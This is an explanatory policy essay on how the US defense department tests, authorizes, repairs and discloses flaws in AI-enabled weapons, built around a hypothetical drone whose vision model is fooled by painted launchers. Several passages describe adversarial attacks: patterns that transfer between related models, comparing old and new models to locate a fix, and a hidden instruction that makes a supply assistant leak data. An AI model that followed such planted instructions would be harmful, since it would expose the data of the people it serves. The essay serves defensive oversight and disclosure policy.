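On September 24, 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It is supposed to replace the Risk Management Framework, the rules under which officials grant authorizations. In a statement published by Breaking Defense (2025), the department called the older framework "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes." GovCIO Media's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* describes the goal as moving from "snapshot in time" compliance to continuous defense.

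The new process has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart from the Defense Department's chief information officer, matches these phases to the older framework's seven steps, and authorization appears to fall under "onboard." Someone would therefore still have to accept the remaining risk before the drone joined a network.

In late 2025 the published policy was a two-page outline and a graphic, according to AFCEA. It called for stress testing before a system could become fully operational, but companies were still waiting to learn how that would work. A government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan and the funding.

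The older framework was still in use well into 2026. The Department of War manual that took effect in February ties cyber tests to the framework's authorizations, and in March DOT&E named the framework as a source of data for its evaluations. In July the department's online policy library still included the framework's instruction, along with a guide to adapting cyber risk management for AI. Searches in late 2026 found no replacement for the instruction. The drone's program would therefore probably still seek its authorization under the older rules.

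Continuous monitoring could help with some of the drone's flaws, though it wouldn't reveal a painted launcher. In the invented attack, a patrol noticed the problem 95 minutes after the red team's first login, and an automatic alert might have saved most of that time. An authorization can traditionally last three years, long enough for a company that retrains every three months to deliver a dozen models. Continuous review would give the official a reason to look at each one.

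Michael Smith, of the security company DigiCert, told AFCEA that the new process would tend to become a checklist too, because someone has to document that each protection works. Chris Usserman, of the network company Infoblox, thought the harder problem would be paying to extend the process to older systems. That matters for weapons, which often stay in service for decades.

### How often do programs repair known flaws?

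The best-known example comes from GAO's 2018 review of weapons. In one test report, a program had corrected only 1 of 20 cyber vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Program officials said they had identified a solution but that, because of contractor error, it had never gone into the system. In another test, the testers exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had found. These two cases come from a larger set of test reports, so they don't give a repair rate for the whole department.

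Some delays have good reasons. Officials from one program told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. A faulty patch might only annoy the users of an email system, but it could be catastrophic on an aircraft. Some deployed weapons must also return to certain places to receive patches. If a supplier releases one patch a month and each takes three months to test, about three patches are always waiting to be installed, even when everyone works on schedule.

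In January 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general began an audit of whether programs had accepted, mitigated or fixed the cyber flaws that testers found. The audit could have provided the missing figures, although it was classified. The inspector general ended it that October because of the pandemic (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Termination of the Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components*, 2020).

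Newer evidence is mostly about commands and bases. In 2020, after another audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that US Southern Command rank every unrepaired flaw from red-team reports and adversarial assessments by risk. It also recommended that the command act immediately on the most serious flaws and put any it couldn't fix at once into an approved repair plan. That recommendation and three others from the audit were still open in June 2026. An open recommendation doesn't prove that the flaws remain, because a command may repair them before auditors close the recommendation.

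The Department of Defense had 330 open cyber recommendations in September 2019, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Reports and Testimonies Regarding Department of Defense Cybersecurity*. The office later reported 459 as of August 2020. The total had risen 39 percent in 11 months, and some of the recommendations dated from 2011. But auditors kept issuing new reports, so the total could grow even if repairs continued at the usual pace. The recommendations came from audits, and each might cover a single policy or thousands of computers.

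A more recent audit covered Air Force installations that count as critical infrastructure. MeriTalk reports that the Air Force had made progress, but that staff shortages and poor communication had left some high-risk flaws unresolved. A weapon program could easily have the same problems if its engineers have moved on to the next version.

The operational test office also repeats some recommendations from year to year. In three successive annual reports, it recommended a supply-chain assessment of the air operations software Block 20 and regular operational tests of Cyber Command's architecture. Both recommendations are for tests rather than repairs, and two examples are too few to show how often programs ignore the office. Comparing every recommendation in successive reports would give a rough estimate.

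### Why flaws in a model are harder to close

An engineer can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines of code or settings, change them and check that the old attack fails. But the drone's model misreads pattern A because of the combined effect of a huge number of parameters, so there may be no single one to correct. The company can retrain the model, but this may change how it responds to other inputs. A model that learns to recognize pattern A might start to label trucks in similar colors as launchers. It might also misread a pattern that had no effect on the previous version.

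The company could instead add a filter that recognizes pattern A and warns the crew. The drone would then pass the original test, but an enemy could stretch the pattern or change its colors until the filter no longer caught it, and the model might still be fooled. Repeating the old attack can therefore show that a password problem is fixed, but it is much weaker evidence that a flaw in a model is fixed.

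Sinha and colleagues' proposal to record a general weakness separately from each working attack helps here. Retraining might close the entry for pattern A, but the general entry would stay open, with its own restrictions and tests, as long as new patterns kept working. The program would also have to keep a trojan's entry open after a repair, because nobody can yet be sure that the repair removed it.

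### Four ways to deal with the painted launcher

Suppose, as before, that the original model finds 92 of 100 launchers in standard paint and 30 of 100 with the strongest pattern. The army considers four responses, again with invented results:

| Response | Painted launchers found, of 100 | Main drawback | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | 65 | It finds only 84 of 100 in standard paint | New patterns designed for the new model, plus standard launchers and other vehicles |
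| Add a thermal camera | 79 | More false alarms, and more weight on the drone | Attacks on both cameras together, with cold engines and heated decoys, plus a cyber test of the new parts |
| Have a soldier check the video | 72 | It takes most of the soldier's time | Ordinary crews in heavy traffic who don't know when a painted launcher will appear |
| Limit the drone's use | 30 | The army needs another way to check roads | An exercise to see whether headquarters obeys the limit |

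The thermal camera's result depends on an assumption. Suppose its detector finds 70 of 100 painted launchers by itself. If the two detectors fail independently, the chance that both miss a launcher is

0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21

Together the two detectors find 79 launchers. But an enemy who learns about the thermal camera can paint the launcher and also cover its engine. If that reduces the thermal detector's score to 20, the pair finds only 44. The pair also raises more false alarms than either detector alone. If each detector mistakes 4 of 100 trucks for launchers, independently of the other, the pair raises about 8 false alarms, more than the 5 that the sample contract clause allows.

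A soldier who watches the raw video might recognize 60 percent of the 70 launchers that the model misses, which would raise the total found from 30 to 72. But if 300 vehicles pass in an hour and each takes ten seconds to check, the soldier spends 50 minutes of every hour checking them. A test with a fresh crew on a quiet road would make this job look much easier than it is.

Combining responses can work better. With both the retrained model and a soldier's check, the crew would report 65 + 0.6 × 35 = 86 painted launchers, more than the 80 the clause requires. The total could be lower if the launchers that fool the retrained model are also harder for people to recognize. The model itself would still miss 35, more than the 22 the clause allows, so an official would have to accept that failure or order another repair.

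A limit on use would let headquarters act on the launchers a drone reports, but not declare a road clear just because the drone reported none. The drone would find no more launchers than before, but fewer patrols would drive into danger. The army could impose this limit within a day, while retraining and a new round of tests might take months. Testers would count how often staff still marked a road as clear on the drone's evidence alone.

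A retrained model or a new camera also changes the system that the authorizing official approved. Under the Department of War manual, testers assess how new components and software releases affect the system's cyber risk, so even a repair to the model can require more work on networks and software.

### The next version, and who pays

Fixing a flaw in the current drone doesn't oblige the company to keep it out of the next one. The army has to turn the finding into a requirement and then into a contract term. "An intruder with one technician's password shall not be able to change the crew's picture" is specific enough to test but leaves the design to the company. A requirement to resist pattern A would be too narrow, so the army should describe the attacker, as this clause does.

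The cyber working group can use the old test results to recommend both changes. The officials responsible for the requirement must then approve the new wording, and the contracting officer must negotiate the terms. If the group waits until the company has designed the next drone, the army may have to pay for another redesign.

Who pays for a repair depends on the contract. If a fixed-price contract required a separate login for each technician, the company would normally have to add it at its own expense. Under a contract that reimburses the company's costs, the government often pays for much of the work. The army would also usually pay to add the logins if the contract had never mentioned them. Three of the five programs in GAO's 2021 review had signed contracts without cyber requirements.

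The program manager must also budget for the retest. Late repairs cost more, as GAO noted about adding cybersecurity to weapons already in service. Adding a $2,000 thermal camera to each drone would cost $40,000 for 20 early drones and $2 million for 1,000 in the field, not counting labor or the drones' time out of service.

### When to accept the risk

In an urgent case, the army should compare the flawed drone with what the unit would have without it. Suppose a unit faces 10 launchers a month and its patrols find 2 of them. If the enemy has painted half its launchers, the unrepaired drone would find about 6 a month. If the unit waited four months for a repair, it would miss about 16 launchers that the drone could have found.

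That advantage may not last. If the enemy paints every launcher, the drone finds 3 a month, only one more than the patrols. The drone could do harm if commanders stopped the patrols and sent troops down roads that looked empty on the screen. The case for accepting the flaw is therefore strongest when the army also limits how commanders use the drone and watches for painted launchers.

The Department of War manual requires cyber tests by both the company and the government, even on the urgent route. The program's tasks also include reviewing repair plans and scheduling further tests for the years after fielding.

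An official who accepts the flaw should sign a record that others can check later. For the drone, it would contain:

- the official's name, the testers' recommendation and any disagreement between them
- the model version, what the attacker knew, and the result of 70 missed launchers in 100
- what the unit expects to gain, and what it would do without the drone
- the limits on use
- the repair, with its owner, deadline and budget
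- an expiry date, and events that would end the acceptance early, such as the enemy capturing a drone

A four-month exception could last as long as the drone does if it has no expiry date. If it had one, an official who wanted to extend it would have to explain why the repair was late and whether the enemy had begun to paint its launchers. If programs kept these records in one database, auditors could count how many accepted flaws the programs eventually repaired.

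## Who is told about the flaws?

An official's record of an accepted flaw helps only the people who are allowed to read it. In the drone example, the record would show that the strongest paint pattern hid the launcher from the model on 70 of 100 flights. The army's testers and program manager know this from the start. Other people could use the finding too, but sharing it with more people raises the risk of a leak.

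| Reader | What they could do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The drone company | Repair the model | The pattern, the pictures from the flights and the model version |
| Units that fly the drone | Check the raw video and keep sending patrols | That paint can hide a launcher, and how often |
| Other programs with a related model | Test their own model | The pattern, or a mock-up to put in front of their camera |
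| Congress's defense committees | Decide whether to pay for more drones | The miss rate, the cost of a repair and who accepted the risk |
| Allied armies that buy the drone | Limit its use and run their own tests | The same as US units, and the pattern if they run tests |
| The public | Judge whether the army buys weapons that work | Results without the details of an attack |

Most of these readers don't need the pattern itself, so the army can warn many people without handing out a working attack.

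### Secret, controlled and public findings

Officials can classify a finding if its release could damage national security. A reader then needs a security clearance and a work-related reason to know it. A special access program further limits access to people whom officials have approved for it. If the drone belonged to such a program, engineers working with a related model on another program might never hear about the paint, even if they had top-secret clearances.

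The government restricts who may receive controlled unclassified information (CUI), even though it isn't secret. Greg Williams, of the watchdog group POGO, considers the category poorly defined. In POGO's *The Bunker* (2026), he recalls that the usual guidance when he was a contractor was "when in doubt, mark it as CUI." In July 2026 the Pentagon applied the label to GAO's entire annual report on the F-35 fighter, so GAO could publish only the title. GAO said this had not happened in two decades of such reports. Some lawmakers could still read the report.

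The operational test office (DOT&E) divides its findings between public summaries and classified reports. The public often learns when testers ran cyber tests but not what they found, as with the ACV-30 vehicle and the KC-46A tanker. This gives an enemy little help, but outsiders can't tell whether a weapon resisted the red team or the team took it over.

### What Congress must receive

The U.S. Code requires the Director to send Congress a report by January 31 each year on the previous fiscal year's operational and live-fire tests. The report must assess any waivers of testing requirements and any departures from test master plans. The fiscal 2025 report went to Congress on March 13, 2026, according to DOT&E (2026), about six weeks late.

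If the Director submits a classified or CUI report, Congress must get an unrestricted version at the same time. Lawmakers added CUI to this rule in December 2022, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. DOT&E had decided to give officials and lawmakers a more specific CUI version of its annual report. Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, to reverse the decision, Defense Daily reported. The amended law still permits a fuller version for officials, as long as there is also an unrestricted one.

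The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* requires a separate report before a major weapon enters full production, and the defense committees must receive exactly the same text as the defense secretary. The secretary may attach comments but can't soften the findings. The Director must also comply with any committee's request for information about operational testing.

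Lawmakers can therefore learn about flaws that the public can't, though they can't normally discuss classified details in an open hearing. These rules don't require the Director to describe attacks on a model separately, so the Director might report that the drone performs poorly against camouflage without explaining that the enemy could compute the pattern.

### The links that DOT&E removed

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to its annual reports from its website, according to POGO. A copy of DOT&E's *Publications* page stored four days earlier still had a menu of 26 reports, from 2000 to 2025, and a public list of the programs the office oversees, approved for release in May. By August 9, DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026) had only a link that required a Common Access Card, the identity card of military staff and some contractors. Director Amy Henninger ordered the reports removed,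 according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which summarizes a Bloomberg article.

The Pentagon's explanation was that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of US weaknesses, as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The danger is plausible. One report might mention that a radio fails in heavy rain, another might list the aircraft that carry it, and a third might note that those aircraft have no backup. Each fact might be harmless alone, but together they suggest when to attack. Analysts could always combine facts this way, but a language model can search 26 long reports much faster.

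But removing the links gave little protection. POGO found that the reports and oversight lists were still on the same website on August 17, where anyone could reach them with a file's address or through a search engine. The group has also posted copies. Foreign intelligence services had had years to download the older reports. A defense official told Responsible Statecraft that the office had moved the reports to a secure network, but did not deny that the old addresses still worked. The official did not clarify whether future reports would be public.

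Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to restore the reports and explain the decision by August 26. In their letter, published by Warren's office, they accept that some findings must be classified but note that all the removed reports were unclassified. The law still entitles Congress to the reports, so Williams went too far in objecting, in POGO's *Administration's Attacks on Pentagon Oversight Will Enable Wasteful Spending and Endanger Troops*, that the Pentagon was keeping Congress "in the dark." But the change does make the reports harder to find for journalists, researchers and voters, who, unlike Congress, have no right to ask the Director for information.

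The removal is less clearly illegal than POGO's account suggests. The rule about an unrestricted version requires the Director to send it to Congress but doesn't mention a website. A separate law, the U.S. Code's *Public availability of Department of Defense reports required by law*, requires the secretary to post reports made to Congress on a public website "to the maximum extent practicable." It exempts information that the secretary decides to withhold in the interest of national security. Hegseth could try to use that exception, but it would be harder to defend for reports that the department had cleared for release and left online for years.

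The Pentagon has restricted access to these reports before. It took them off its website after the September 11, 2001 attacks, though people could still ask for printed copies. Tom Christie, who directed the office at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was, "why advertise that our weapons don't work." Christie wanted the reports back online so the public could hold programs accountable, with sensitive details kept in a classified version. The office later posted every report from 1999 through 2009, according to Inside Defense's *DOT&E And The Internet*.

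*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Defense News, August 31, 2026) still described the official collection as open only to cardholders. A search of news from mid-September onward found no report that DOT&E had restored the links. The Pentagon promised that "defense partners" with the right clearance would keep their access, according to Kurs' *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*, but it is unclear whether the term means allies, companies or both.

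### A flaw in one model can affect others

Attacks can transfer from one product to another, just as a paint pattern designed with a substitute model can fool the drone. Suppose the drone's company also sells a camera that watches for vehicles at a border, and it trained the drone's and camera's models from the same base model, with many of the same pictures. A pattern that fools the drone could then fool the camera too.

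The border program can check whether the attack transfers by putting the drone testers' mock-ups in front of its own camera. Suppose the camera misses the standard launcher on 10 of 100 passes and the painted one on 45. Then the attack transfers, though it works less well than on the drone. If the camera had missed both equally often, the program would know only that this pattern doesn't transfer, and a pattern designed for the camera might still succeed.

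Ordinary software flaws also spread between products, but one patch from the supplier can often fix every affected product. The drone and the border camera have separately trained models, so each needs its own repair and tests. If the drone program doesn't share its finding, the border program may buy a camera with a weakness the army has already paid to discover.

Commercial language models make this problem larger because civilians use them too. Suppose army testers find a hidden instruction that makes the supply assistant send its stock figures to a stranger. The same instruction might make a hospital's assistant send out patient records. If the army tells nobody, the hospital and the army's own suppliers stay exposed.

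A repair can also reveal the flaw. When a company patches ordinary software, attackers compare the old and new versions to find what changed. An enemy that captured one drone with the old model and one with the new could similarly show both models the same pictures and look for those on which they disagree. If the company had trained the new model on pattern A, many of the disagreements might involve similar patterns, which the enemy could then use against drones that still had the old model. A filter that recognizes pattern A would reveal more, because it contains a description of the attack.

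### The process for software flaws

US agencies sometimes find flaws in commercial software that they could use for spying or cyberattack. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is their procedure for deciding whether to tell the company instead. Under rules that the White House published in November 2017, the process works roughly as follows:

1. An agency finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known, and submits it to the National Security Agency, which administers the process.
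2. Other agencies say whether the flaw affects their work.
3. A board with members from several departments, including Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce, weighs the options. It considers how many people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether the company can fix it.
4. The board normally tells the company or keeps the flaw secret. It can also choose something in between, such as warning allied governments in confidence or giving out protective advice that doesn't identify the flaw.
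5. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it looks at the decision again every year.

The 2017 rules define a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in an information system or its components, but they don't mention machine learning. A bug in the software that runs the drone's model would clearly fit. A hidden instruction that works on a commercial language model could reasonably fit too, because the product has many users and its developer can respond. The painted launcher is harder to classify, since the enemy never touches the computer and the model's developer may have no lasting fix.

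The process is also a poor substitute for good contracts. It is mainly for deciding whether the government should exploit a flaw in somebody else's product. The army has no reason to exploit flaws in its own drone, and its contract should already let testers report them to the company. It is harder to decide whether to warn other customers who use a related model, and the 2017 rules give little guidance on that.

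### Secrecy against disclosure

The case for secrecy is strongest when an attack is easy to carry out and the repair is slow. An enemy needs only paint to use pattern A, while the army might need months to retrain the model, test it and update every drone. Publishing the pattern would help even enemies with no machine-learning specialists. Confidentiality can also make testing more honest, because a company may give a red team more access if it doesn't expect the results to become public.

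But secrecy protects the drone only until the enemy finds the flaw independently. Suppose the enemy has a 5 percent chance of finding it each month, independent of other months. The chance of discovery is then about 19 percent during a four-month repair and 84 percent over three years. Nobody knows the true rate, and it would rise if the enemy captured a drone. Still, the calculation supports keeping a flaw secret briefly while the company repairs it, rather than permanently when nobody intends to fix it.

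The case for disclosure is that programs sometimes leave known flaws unrepaired, as GAO found in 2018. Public reports won't make every manager fix such flaws, but they give lawmakers, journalists and competing companies a reason to ask about them. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that DOT&E's older reports let readers see which weapons were winners and which were losers. He thought the newer ones mostly didn't, even before the office removed the links.

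Both arguments can be right because they concern different information. The case for secrecy is strongest for the pattern, the model's parameters and the exact conditions in which the attack works. Disclosure can leave out most of that, since a voter or a member of Congress can ask why the army bought a drone that fails against painted launchers without knowing which paint to use. Removing all unclassified summaries is therefore hard to justify, particularly when DOT&E already keeps many of its cyber findings classified. The summaries may still contain facts useful to an enemy, but officials could remove those individually.

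### Sharing part of a finding

When testers find a flaw in a commercial model, the army should usually tell the company first, in confidence. The government already has a similar channel for civilian tests. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for security testing before deploying them. The department soon took the details off its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Such an agreement can let testers and engineers discuss an attack privately, but outsiders need to know that the agreement exists and what it covers.

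The army could publish the attack later. People who find ordinary software flaws often give the company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to prepare a patch before publishing them. A fixed period suits a model less well, because retraining may fail or leave related patterns effective. The army could instead wait until the last drone with the old model has left service and testers have tried the pattern on the new model. It should also set a date for reviewing the decision, so that publication isn't put off indefinitely.

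Auditors can show the public that problems remain without revealing how to exploit them by publishing a report with the sensitive passages blacked out. The Pentagon's inspector general did this in May 2026 with *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository*, which examined one of the department's data platforms. The public version omits controlled unclassified information but still shows that 10 of the 12 recommendations were unresolved, because the responsible official had not agreed with them or fully addressed them.

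Totals can reveal even less about any one system. DOT&E already publishes the number of weapons it judges survivable. It could add how many fielded systems contain AI, how many of those had their models attacked by testers before fielding, how many serious flaws the testers found, and how many of those flaws were still open at fielding. If the army had only one reconnaissance drone, a separate line for reconnaissance drones would reveal that drone's results, so DOT&E could group all aircraft together or combine several years.
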